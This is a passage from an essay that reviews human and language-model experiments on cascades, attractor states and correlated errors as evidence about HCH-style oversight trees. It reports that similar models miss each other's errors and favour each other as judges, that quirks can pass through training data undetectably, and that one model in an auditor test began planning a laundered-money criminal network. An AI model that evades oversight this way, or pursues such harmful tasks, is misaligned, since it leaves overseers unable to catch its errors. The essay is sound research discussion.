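Economists usually use two urns to study information cascades, in which people follow others' earlier choices instead of their own evidence. One urn holds mostly blue balls and the other mostly red, and the participants don't know which one the experimenter is using. Each participant privately sees one ball from that urn, then publicly guesses which urn it came from.

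Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known version in 1997, with six people guessing in turn. Each ball had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the right urn. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues compared those results with their own. In 64% of Anderson and Holt's 45 sequences, a cascade formed and lasted to the end, and in another 27%, one formed and then broke. People who saw a ball that contradicted the cascade went with the ball more than a quarter of the time, although in theory they should have followed the crowd. By the paper's formula, perfectly rational players would end up in a wrong cascade about a quarter of the time with these urns.

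Six people may be too few to show what happens to a cascade over time, so Goeree and colleagues used sequences of 20 or 40. Lasting cascades became rare. Only 25 of the 322 sequences had one that formed and held to the end, while the typical sequence had at least three short-lived ones. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had seen a ball that contradicted it, so their guesses gave everyone after them real information.

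Breaks were more likely to correct a wrong cascade than to overturn a right one. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was usually wrong too, but it was right about 21% of the time, while a right cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Better evidence made cascades harder to break. When each ball was right three-quarters of the time, 28 of 30 sequences had a lasting cascade, presumably because people had better reason to trust the guesses before theirs.

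It is unclear whether copies would break cascades as often as the people in these experiments did. If the people who broke them were stubborn by nature, a group needs a few stubborn members to break a cascade, and in a tree of copies either everyone is stubborn or no one is. If no one is, the first cascade might never break. But Goeree and colleagues explained their results with a model in which anyone may deviate at random, more often when they would lose little by being wrong. If that model is right, copies would break cascades too.

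Other researchers doubt that people in these experiments reason as the theory assumes. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than one in ten could make the necessary deductions. Professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade joined fewer wrong cascades than college students did, which suggests that experience helps. HCH's tendency to form wrong cascades would then depend a good deal on whom it copies.

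### The same songs in eight worlds

Every historical mania happened only once, so nobody knows whether a slightly different start would have produced a different one. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same small market several times. On a website, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero in each world.

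In all eight worlds, hits were bigger and failures were worse than among people who chose without seeing the counts. Which songs became hits also differed between worlds. Both effects grew when Salganik and colleagues sorted the songs by popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The songs that independent choosers judged best rarely did badly, and those they judged worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere between hit and failure.

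If the copies shared a notebook, their tree would resemble one of these eight worlds. They might agree strongly on an answer that the copies in a second run would have rejected just as strongly. Running the tree several times would reveal this, as long as something varied between runs.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 people took part in a similar market after the experimenters had secretly reversed the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs' false popularity became real as participants followed the ranking, but the overall ranking did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs recovered. A good enough answer can overcome a bad start, but many of the questions people would put to HCH have answers whose quality is harder to recognize than a catchy song's.

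### Agreement without accuracy

People influence each other's beliefs about plain facts as well as their taste in songs. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students for numerical estimates and let some of them see what others had said before trying again. The estimates moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who see others' estimates usually move toward the most common values, which is dangerous if the group leans in the wrong direction. Its estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong number, and the agreement looks like a reason for confidence.

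Social influence doesn't always make estimates worse. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. The effect depended on the combination of how much a few people dominated the network and how the initial estimates were distributed. A parent in HCH deciding whether helpers should see each other's estimates would therefore have to know what the helpers would say on their own.

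### When everyone wants the dots to be green

*Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on groups in which everyone was given the same bias. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which color was more common. Every correct answer earned money. Some participants also earned money for each dot of one color, whatever they answered. People who hope for green dots tend to see more of them, though a perfectly rational person would ignore the bonus when judging the dots.

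The 2,400 participants took part in waves. Some worked alone, while others first saw how eight people in the previous wave had judged a similar picture. The experimenters presented those judgments as if the earlier participants had earned their bonus for the same color. This setup is much like a tree in which each copy asks eight helpers the same question.

| Participants | Chose their bonus color | Answered correctly |
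|---|---|---|
| Alone, no color bonus | 52.6% | 60.4% |
| Alone, color bonus | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| In a network, no color bonus | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| In a network, color bonus | 61.8% | 64.6% |

(Participants without a bonus still had a randomly assigned color, which they didn't know about.) Seeing other people's judgments made the participants with a bonus both more accurate and more biased. Hardy and colleagues' model explains how both can happen. If k of n earlier people chose green, the log odds that the next person chooses green are

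α(k − n/2) + γ + β,

where α is the weight of each earlier judgment, γ is the evidence from the dots and β is the person's bias toward green. The evidence and the bias enter the formula in the same way. Both influence the first wave, whose judgments then influence the second, so the network amplifies both.

When the bias is small, the formula implies that a long series of waves multiplies it by about

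1/(1 − αn/4).

Hardy and colleagues estimated α at 0.232, and n was 8, which gives a factor of about 1.9. The results were close to this, as people who worked alone chose their bonus color at a rate 6.2 percentage points above 50%, and people in networks chose theirs at a rate 11.8 points above 50%.

The bias levels off because αn/4 is below 1. With 18 or more earlier judgments of the same weight, αn/4 would be above 1, and even a slight bias would grow into a much stronger one. This threshold is similar to the one at which uptake times branching factor equals 1. But people who see more judgments may give each one less weight, so a larger group wouldn't necessarily cross the threshold.

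A second experiment, with 2,464 people, tested a remedy. The bias accumulates because each wave sees a biased sample of opinion, so Hardy and colleagues had a program adjust the sample. The program weighted each judgment by the chance that an unbiased person would make it, divided by the chance that the person who made it would do so. It then drew eight judgments at random according to those weights and showed them to the next person.

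Suppose an unbiased person would call a picture green 60% of the time, and people with a bonus for green would do so 70% of the time. Each "green" then gets a weight of 6/7 and each "blue" 4/3. If six of eight people said green, the next person would see about 5.3 greens on average instead of six.

Participants who worked alone chose their bonus color 54% of the time, compared with 56.7% in ordinary networks and 54.5% in networks with the adjustment. Accuracy was 57.4% for people working alone, 63% in ordinary networks and 62.1% with the adjustment. The adjustment therefore removed most of the added bias while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

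The program needed an estimate of what an unbiased person would say, but not the right answers. Hardy and colleagues could make this estimate because half of the participants had a bonus for blue and half for green, so the average bias was zero. In a tree where everyone hopes for green, the average opinion is biased, and nothing inside the tree reveals by how much. The method also works on choices between two colors, and it's far from obvious how to reweight an essay.

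A parent could do better by measuring the person's biases before making any copies. People tend to underestimate large quantities, for example. *Crowd control* describes an experiment in which 216 students answered 36 estimation questions, saw some of the other students' estimates and answered again. When the experimenters chose estimates that skewed high, the students underestimated less. If the person in HCH has known weaknesses, a program could similarly choose which answers to show each copy, but it couldn't correct for a weakness that no one had noticed.

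### Strangers who feel pressure, copies who don't

All of these experiments used groups of different people, whose variety helps to stop an idea, so they may underestimate how far it would spread among copies. But they may also overestimate the spread, because people in groups often go along with others to win approval or avoid looking foolish. A copy in HCH has less reason to do so, since no one will remember the disagreement or hold it against them.

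Social pressure probably wasn't the main cause in most of these experiments. In the dot experiment, participants saw only a count of anonymous judgments. In the music market, they saw download counts. The students who learned about bars didn't know that other students were involved, and the participants in Jagiello and Hills's chains wrote to people they would never meet. Only the participants in the triclosan experiment talked to each other, and the chains of written messages showed a similar rise in negativity.

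People in these experiments seem to have followed others largely because others' judgments were useful, as the gains in accuracy in the dot experiment confirm. A copy would have at least as much reason to trust another copy. But the participants had little time, and little money was at stake. Someone with a whole day and an important question would probably catch more errors, and so might accept false ideas much less often.

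It is harder to tell from data like these how copies of one person would differ from strangers, because an average rate of uptake doesn't show whether everybody repeats an idea occasionally or a few people repeat it every time. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the same person the same message many times and erase their memory each time, which is easy only in HCH.

Memory also helps groups of people recover from mistakes. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players facing a possible simulated disaster could tell their neighbors in a network that they were safe or in danger. False reassurances spread faster than true warnings because people passed on reassuring messages more readily than alarming ones, not because the reassurances were false. In the triclosan chains, the bias was toward alarm, so its direction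 evidently depends on the situation.

In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, groups played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but in later rounds the warnings spread further. Copies in HCH start each task with the same memories, so each is like a player in the first round. A copy could benefit from experience only if the person had it before being copied, or if another copy wrote down what it had learned and the first copy believed it.

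### Ought's attempt to divide the work

A series of experiments by Ought is the closest anyone has come to running HCH with people. In its factored cognition project, Ought (2018) set out to learn whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who didn't know the big picture. The early participants were mostly volunteers who knew the research, and Ought later hired contractors.

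By the end of that year, Ought had two web apps for the experiments. In Mosaic, people broke questions into subquestions, as copies do in HCH. In Relay, they could divide the work however they liked. *solving math problems by relay* describes how people in the Relay experiment took ten-minute turns at a problem and left notes for whoever came next. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that clearly needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that program in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, but work is much harder to divide when nobody can identify its parts.

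In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to build answers from pieces and began asking them to choose between answers that others had written. According to *Ought's What we do and why (2019)*, one reason was that even moderately interesting tasks needed enormous trees. Checking an answer also tends to be easier than producing one.

A typical question asked what a music reviewer thought of an album. A judge, who could read at most 650 characters, roughly a paragraph, had to choose between two answers. One came from an honest expert who had read the whole review, and the other from an expert whose job was to mislead the judge. Neither expert could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six further questions. For each one, the two experts gave competing answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. The judges at the bottom chose without asking anything.

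Errors could pass upward easily in this arrangement. A judge who misread a question might choose the dishonest answer, and the judge above would then rely on it. Ought found that even skilled, well-trained participants made such mistakes, and began giving the same work to several people and holding a vote. At that point, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

The trees remained too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one question for more than two months. They produced 42 subquestions and completed or attempted 195 assignments, but never reached a final answer. To get results at all, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the tree more like a chain.

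Ought was looking for strategies that would lead judges to the honest answer, and it did not report looking for ideas that spread from one worker to another. The design would have made such ideas hard to find, because judges mostly chose between existing answers instead of writing their own, had only a paragraph to read, and knew that one of the experts was trying to fool them. Ought thanked its participants for sneaking jokes into the malicious answers but didn't say whether any reappeared further up a tree.

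The experiments were also too small to catch a rare idea arising by chance. Even if one assignment in a thousand produced such an idea, a tree of 195 assignments would contain one less than a fifth of the time. To study spread on this scale, researchers would have to plant an idea and see who repeated it.

In a later experiment, Ought divided arguments about movie reviews into one to five steps and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants could spot some bad arguments, because arguments for false claims often needed an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were sound, and Ought called the method brittle. Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and doesn't appear to have published further results of this kind.

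The disagreement was a problem for Ought, but it was also useful, because a step that readers disagree about probably should be checked again. Copies of one person might disagree too rarely to reveal which steps need checking.

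## Experiments with copies of one language model: drift and shared errors

Every new conversation with a language model starts an instance with no memory of the others. An experimenter can't erase a person's memory between trials, so instances of one model are the closest thing to HCH's copies that anyone can test.

Copies of a model are still quite different from copies of a person. A model's character comes from the writing of millions of people rather than from one life. It also comes from further training that rewards helpful answers, which may make the model unusually ready to go along with whoever it is talking to. An instance has no skeptical friends or routine to return to when an exchange gets strange, whereas a human copy would at least remember having them. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two instances can answer the same question differently. Experimenters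 control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, and higher settings give less probable words a better chance.

### Fifty retellings

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran transmission chains with language models in place of people. In each chain, a model instance received a human-written text and an instruction, and its output went to a fresh instance with the same instruction, for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, or 1,800 chains in total. A program scored every text for toxicity (roughly, rudeness), positivity, difficulty and length.

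To estimate where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final score = I + s × starting score.

If s is between 0 and 1, feeding the result through chain after chain would bring the score ever closer to

I/(1 − s),

which is the attractor's position. Each chain closes a fraction 1 − s of the remaining gap, and this fraction is the attractor's strength. Suppose that positivity runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. The attractor is then at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends its first chain at 0.1, and a cheerful one that starts at 1 ends at 0.7.

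Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to meet. If chains ended at random scores unrelated to their starting scores, s would be zero and the attractor would have full strength. A high strength therefore shows that a chain's final score depends little on its starting score, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts for idealized learners, but not that all chains end in the same place. With the two Llama 3 models, for example, positivity scores split into two clusters, and a single estimated position can't describe both.

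The attractors were strongest for toxicity, which soon fell almost to zero whatever the starting text. In the human chains about triclosan, by contrast, messages became more alarming. Extra training as an assistant strengthened the attractor, but models without it ended up at much the same low level of toxicity, so the politeness doesn't come only from that training. Models don't always drift toward agreeable text, however. Perez and colleagues cite earlier chain experiments in which models, like people, tended to favor negative information.

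The strength of attraction depended heavily on the instruction. It was strongest when the instances continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. A copy in an ordinary HCH tree has a definite question to answer, which should limit drift. But a copy who has to improve on yesterday's notes has a much more open-ended task, so a long chain of such copies, the arrangement most like ordinary research, may drift the most.

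The result of one step was often a poor guide to the result of many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. This is a problem for the proposal to look for dangerous messages by trying 10⁸ of them on the person, because such a test records one reaction at a time and could miss a slow drift in which every reaction looks fine.

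Repeated rephrasing may preserve a text's tone but still get stuck in a few wordings. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that paraphrased human texts 15 times in a row. The models soon began to cycle through a small set of versions, and alternating between different models or prompts barely disrupted the cycles. This is discouraging for using different people at alternate levels of HCH, though two people may differ more in which arguments sway them than two models differ in how they paraphrase.

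### Two instances with nothing to do

A chain passes text in one direction, but two instances can also talk to each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which reports how the model performed in testing, describes conversations between two instances given only a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the instances quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or stretches of blank space.

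Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

The state seems to depend on a long conversation that neither side can leave. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they usually said goodbye before the spiritual part began. In weak HCH, a copy writes only one answer, so nothing like this could develop between two copies. Strong HCH allows follow-up messages, so the risk is greater, although a copy that must answer a question by the end of the day has a reason to stop.

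Later Claude models behaved differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models:

| Model | Most common topic | A common way to end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Trading single emoji (57%) |
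| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The ecstatic endings disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, which supports the earlier suggestion that attractors are easier to remove than adversarial examples. But the newer models settled into other patterns, so removing one attractor may just lead to another. For example, some pairs began by inventing a small task to work on together, then dropped it within a few turns.

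Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar behavior in other companies' models. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that began with prompts like "talk about anything". Two instances of GPT 5.2 started building things. In one conversation, they kept refining a document called a "Growth Contract", and each asked the other for the personal details needed to complete it, which neither had.

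The pattern also appears when the instances are given a topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), seven models debated 20 controversial subjects, either with another instance of the same model or with a different model. When a model debated itself, the position it ended in depended more on the model than on the subject. This matches the earlier argument about large attractors, which predicted that answers to quite different questions would start to look alike. Debates between two different models usually ended somewhere between the positions each model reached when debating itself.

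*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* also includes automatic scores for the emotions in each message. Although the models were supposed to be arguing, the average score for admiration rose between the early and late parts of a debate from 0.06 to 0.21 for Gemini Flash Lite and from 0.03 to 0.14 for Qwen 3.5. It fell slightly for Grok 4.1.

Whether the bliss attractor has gone depends partly on what counts as bliss. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as judge and sorted each dialogue into one of six phases, of which the last two were meditative convergence and compression into symbols. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.5 itself, each from a different company, reached those two phases before the dialogue was half over and stayed there. Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the generation in which Anthropic found no ecstatic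 endings. The results probably differ because these phases include calmer endings than the all-caps affirmations and celebratory emoji that Anthropic counted, though the prompts may also have been different.

### How a slight leaning adds up

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the state to a small bias that builds up as each message responds to the one before. Claude leans toward talk of consciousness and bliss, but too slightly for anyone to notice in an ordinary answer.

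Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose we score the spiritual tone of a message from 0 to 100, and each message keeps 95% of the previous message's score and adds 2 points. The first message scores 2, which nobody would notice. The seventh scores 12, the tenth 16 and the thirtieth 31, and the score eventually levels off at

2/(1 − 0.95) = 40.

This applies Perez and colleagues' formula for an attractor's position to single messages instead of whole chains. The result depends heavily on how much of the previous message's tone each message keeps. If each keeps only half, the score levels off at 4.

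A copy in HCH reads ten answers, so a rare idea that appears in only one of them, such as the leaf's lament about comfortable officials, has little influence on the tone of the copy's own answer. But a slight leaning that belongs to the person is in all ten answers, so averaging them doesn't remove it. A question that dictates most of what the copy writes protects against this kind of drift. Tone has much more room to vary when a copy is deciding what a country owes its prisoners than when they are adding up the cost of X-rays.

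### The same wrong answers

Shared leanings affect factual answers too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two different models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

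Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. The two models closest to being copies, a Llama model that handles images and the text-only model it was based on, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But pairs of accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement may not come from flaws specific to the models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both reject it and may well pick the right one, which the scoring will count as a shared error. Some wrong answers are also tempting to almost anyone, including people. These experiments had no human comparison group, so they can't show whether models agree on errors more than people would.

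Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for how accurate the models are. They worked out how often two models would choose the same option, and how often they would do so by chance if they had the same accuracies but made unrelated errors. The similarity is

(actual agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

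Suppose two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly. They would agree 28% of the time by chance, so if they agree 50% of the time, their similarity is about 0.31. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than by chance.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a bad sign for plans to have AI systems check each other. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the result provides little direct evidence about current ones.

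### Marking a copy's homework

A parent in HCH often has to decide whether a helper's answer is right without knowing the correct answer. Goel and colleagues put nine language models in this position as judges. Using only their own knowledge, the judges marked other models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong.

The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order. The link between similarity and marks remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy, though it was weaker for the larger judges. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

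When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored higher than they deserved, because any wrong answer they shared with the key counted as right. Models more accurate than the key scored lower than they deserved. A copy in HCH who checks a helper's work from memory would make both kinds of mistake. The second could be just as serious, because the copy would be rejecting a helper who had found out something the copy didn't know.

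Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers whose preferences were random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none, because different models tended to rank the same people low. Something similar could happen to a correction in HCH. If 20 leaves in different branches each discovered that the tuberculosis surveys were fraudulent, 20 copies of someone who trusts official surveys might well all dismiss the news, while 20 independent readers would be very unlikely to.

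The same similarity could limit how much a model learns in iterated amplification, where it trains on the answers of a team of its own instances. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had differed more before training. Accounting for the gap in accuracy between the models removed much of that relationship, but not all of it. A model that learns from its own instances already shares most of their mistakes, though dividing up the work may still let the team answer questions that one instance can't.

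### Fifty answers and one river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied copies more directly. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each of many models, at temperature 1. A separate program rated how similar two answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two Qwen models independently wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

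Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20–32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity, but there is much less repetition than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

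A later test reproduced the best-known example in a modified form. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models the same request 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, some of which offered several metaphors. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and many other images appeared less often. Of the 12 topics they tested, time also produced some of the least varied answers. Nobody has asked 750 people the same question, and many of them would probably say "river" too.

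No instance in these experiments had seen another's answer. If researchers found that four out of five answers in a tree of instances compared time to a river, they might conclude that the metaphor had spread, even though almost every instance would have written it anyway. Any study of contagion among copies therefore needs a comparison group that never encounters the idea. In the simple model, the river metaphor has a very high seeding rate, so it would reach the root even if no copy ever took an idea from another.

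Opinions can be just as uniform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings about its own circumstances as mildly positive, and that these ratings were highly consistent across repeated interviews. The model often added that it might be answering positively only because of its training. A parent in HCH who hears the same opinion from ten copies should have a similar doubt, since all ten may hold it because of something that happened to the person years ago.

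Schaeffer and colleagues found that simply changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. This somewhat supports having a parent in HCH word a question differently for each helper, though more varied metaphors don't guarantee more varied mistakes.

### A fondness for wolves, hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can influence another through training data in a way no reader would notice. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers often came to prefer the same animal, although the animal appeared nowhere in the data. They called this effect subliminal learning, and it occurred mainly when the teacher and student had started out as the same model.

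This effect requires the student to train on the numbers, which changes its internal settings, or weights. It does not occur in HCH itself, where a copy only reads the numbers and writes an answer. The finding matters for systems trained to approximate HCH, such as iterated amplification, where teacher and student have a great deal in common. A quirk could then pass from one round to the next in answers that look ordinary, and a filter that rejects suspicious text would not catch it.

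The effect may be too fragile to matter much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" sets how complicated it can be. They generated 10,000 lists of numbers with each teacher, discarded any that contained anything else, and trained students at a range of ranks. Students picked up the teacher's preference at middling ranks, but the effect weakened at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

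The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers to questions such as what its favorite animal was. After training, at the best rank, it mentioned them in 50%, but only if the conversation began with the same standing instruction as in training. With no instruction, it mentioned them in 13%.

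Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

### Odd, false or harmful?

Most of the attractors in these experiments were odd and did little damage. Texts became more polite, paraphrases kept returning to earlier wordings, and instances with no task congratulated each other. The talk of cosmic unity is hard to call false, because nothing in the conversation could confirm or refute it. That may be part of why it lasts, since a claim about tuberculosis would sooner or later be checked against data.

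An assigned task didn't always prevent the drift. In some of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, another model acted as an auditor and gave it specific tasks, some of them harmful. In about 13% of these interactions, Opus 4 still entered the blissful state within 50 turns. In one, it began by planning a criminal network with laundered cryptocurrency and ended with Buddhist-sounding verse about a gateless gate. The drift interrupted a harmful task in that case, but it would also ruin a useful one, such as planning how to screen prisoners for tuberculosis. A root who received verse would notice that something had gone wrong. Subtler drift, such as growing admiration for whatever the last message said, would be harder to spot and probably more damaging.

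Plainly false answers were common in the experiments on shared errors, but they had not spread from one model to another. Each model got the question wrong on its own, and a similar model then missed the error. This is good evidence for two parts of shared susceptibility: similar minds make the same mistakes, and they are poor at catching them in each other. It is weaker evidence for the part that most worries critics of HCH, that an argument that persuades one copy will persuade the next. To show that, an experimenter would have to find instances that answer correctly when asked alone, show them another instance's mistaken argument, and count how many change their answers.

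## Experiments with groups of models: does the layout contain errors?

A tree is only one way to connect copies. Engineers who build systems from several language models also use chains, open discussions and teams with a manager, and researchers have compared how well these layouts handle mistakes. If one layout reliably stopped errors, it would matter less how easily a single copy falls for a bad argument.

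### Four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They ran 260 combinations of model, layout and task set, giving each the same tools and the same total budget of text. They planted no errors and measured those the agents made themselves.

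| Layout | Who talks to whom | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent | Workers each send an answer to an aggregator, which joins them together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | All workers debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | Workers talk only to an orchestrator, which gives them tasks and checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
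| Hybrid | As in the centralized layout, plus some talk between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the text the agents produced in each run, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues also divided the share of tasks a team failed by the share a single agent failed, and got roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table imply even lower ratios for most layouts, since independent teams failed 63% of tasks, centralized teams 54% and single agents 53%.

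In the independent layout, as in HCH, workers never see each other's answers, but the aggregator doesn't compare the answers either. A parent who worked this way would send up all ten answers even if one was confident and wrong. The centralized layout matches HCH better because its workers are just as isolated, but its orchestrator cross-checks their reasoning before combining their answers. Centralized teams left out facts they needed at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. The difference was smaller for calculation errors, at 18.3% compared with 20.9–24.1%, perhaps because a slightly wrong number is hard to notice.

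The benefit also depended on the task. Centralized teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where several agents can research different aspects of a company at once, but 50% worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. All these teams had a single layer of workers, so the results can't show what happens to an error over nine handoffs.

### A center that makes things worse

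A similar layout failed badly in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested it with five instances of one small model, again without planting errors. The instances first answered each question separately. Choi and colleagues then either took a majority vote, let the instances read each other's answers and revise their own, or had a central instance read all the answers and write a new one for the group.

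A single instance of Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of questions correctly on average across seven sets. Voting raised accuracy to 77% and two rounds of open discussion raised it to 74%, but using a central instance lowered it to 66%. On arithmetic, an instance working alone was right 81% of the time and the vote 99%, but the central instance was right only 43% of the time, even after reading five mostly correct answers.

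This result is worrying for HCH, because a parent also reads a set of answers and writes a new one. The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that the orchestrator in the first had to check the answers, while the central instance in the second mainly rewrote them. The central instance also did worse than the vote mainly on calculations. On medical and common-sense questions, Qwen's central instance beat the vote by two or three percentage points. With a larger version of the model, the central instance still scored only 80% on school mathematics, compared with 94% for the vote. These results support the earlier suggestion that a program should tally the answers when several helpers have the same question.

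Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation for why discussion adds so little to voting. Suppose an agent starts with a tally of three imaginary votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from instances like itself and adds them to the tally. On average three of them are right, which brings the tally to six out of ten, still 60%. In a particular run only one of the five might be right. The tally then drops to four out of ten, and the agent will mislead others more often in the next round. Discussion can therefore make a group more or less accurate in a particular run, but on average it leaves accuracy unchanged. Such a process is called a martingale. Consistent with this explanation, the instances' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

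The most important assumption is that an agent gives a right answer no more weight than a wrong one. If truth were more persuasive than error, discussion would help, and so would a tree. To see how much, Choi and colleagues never let an instance change an answer once it was right. This raised accuracy after five rounds of open discussion from about 71% to 83%, but it requires already knowing the answers. A rule without that requirement, under which an instance keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, reached 75%, which is still less accurate than taking one vote with no discussion.

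### When the lone dissenter is right

Debates between models show how often an agent abandons a right answer after reading a mistaken argument. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions, read the reasoning of both other models and answer again, for two rounds. The errors came from the models themselves, which could check a claim only by thinking about it again.

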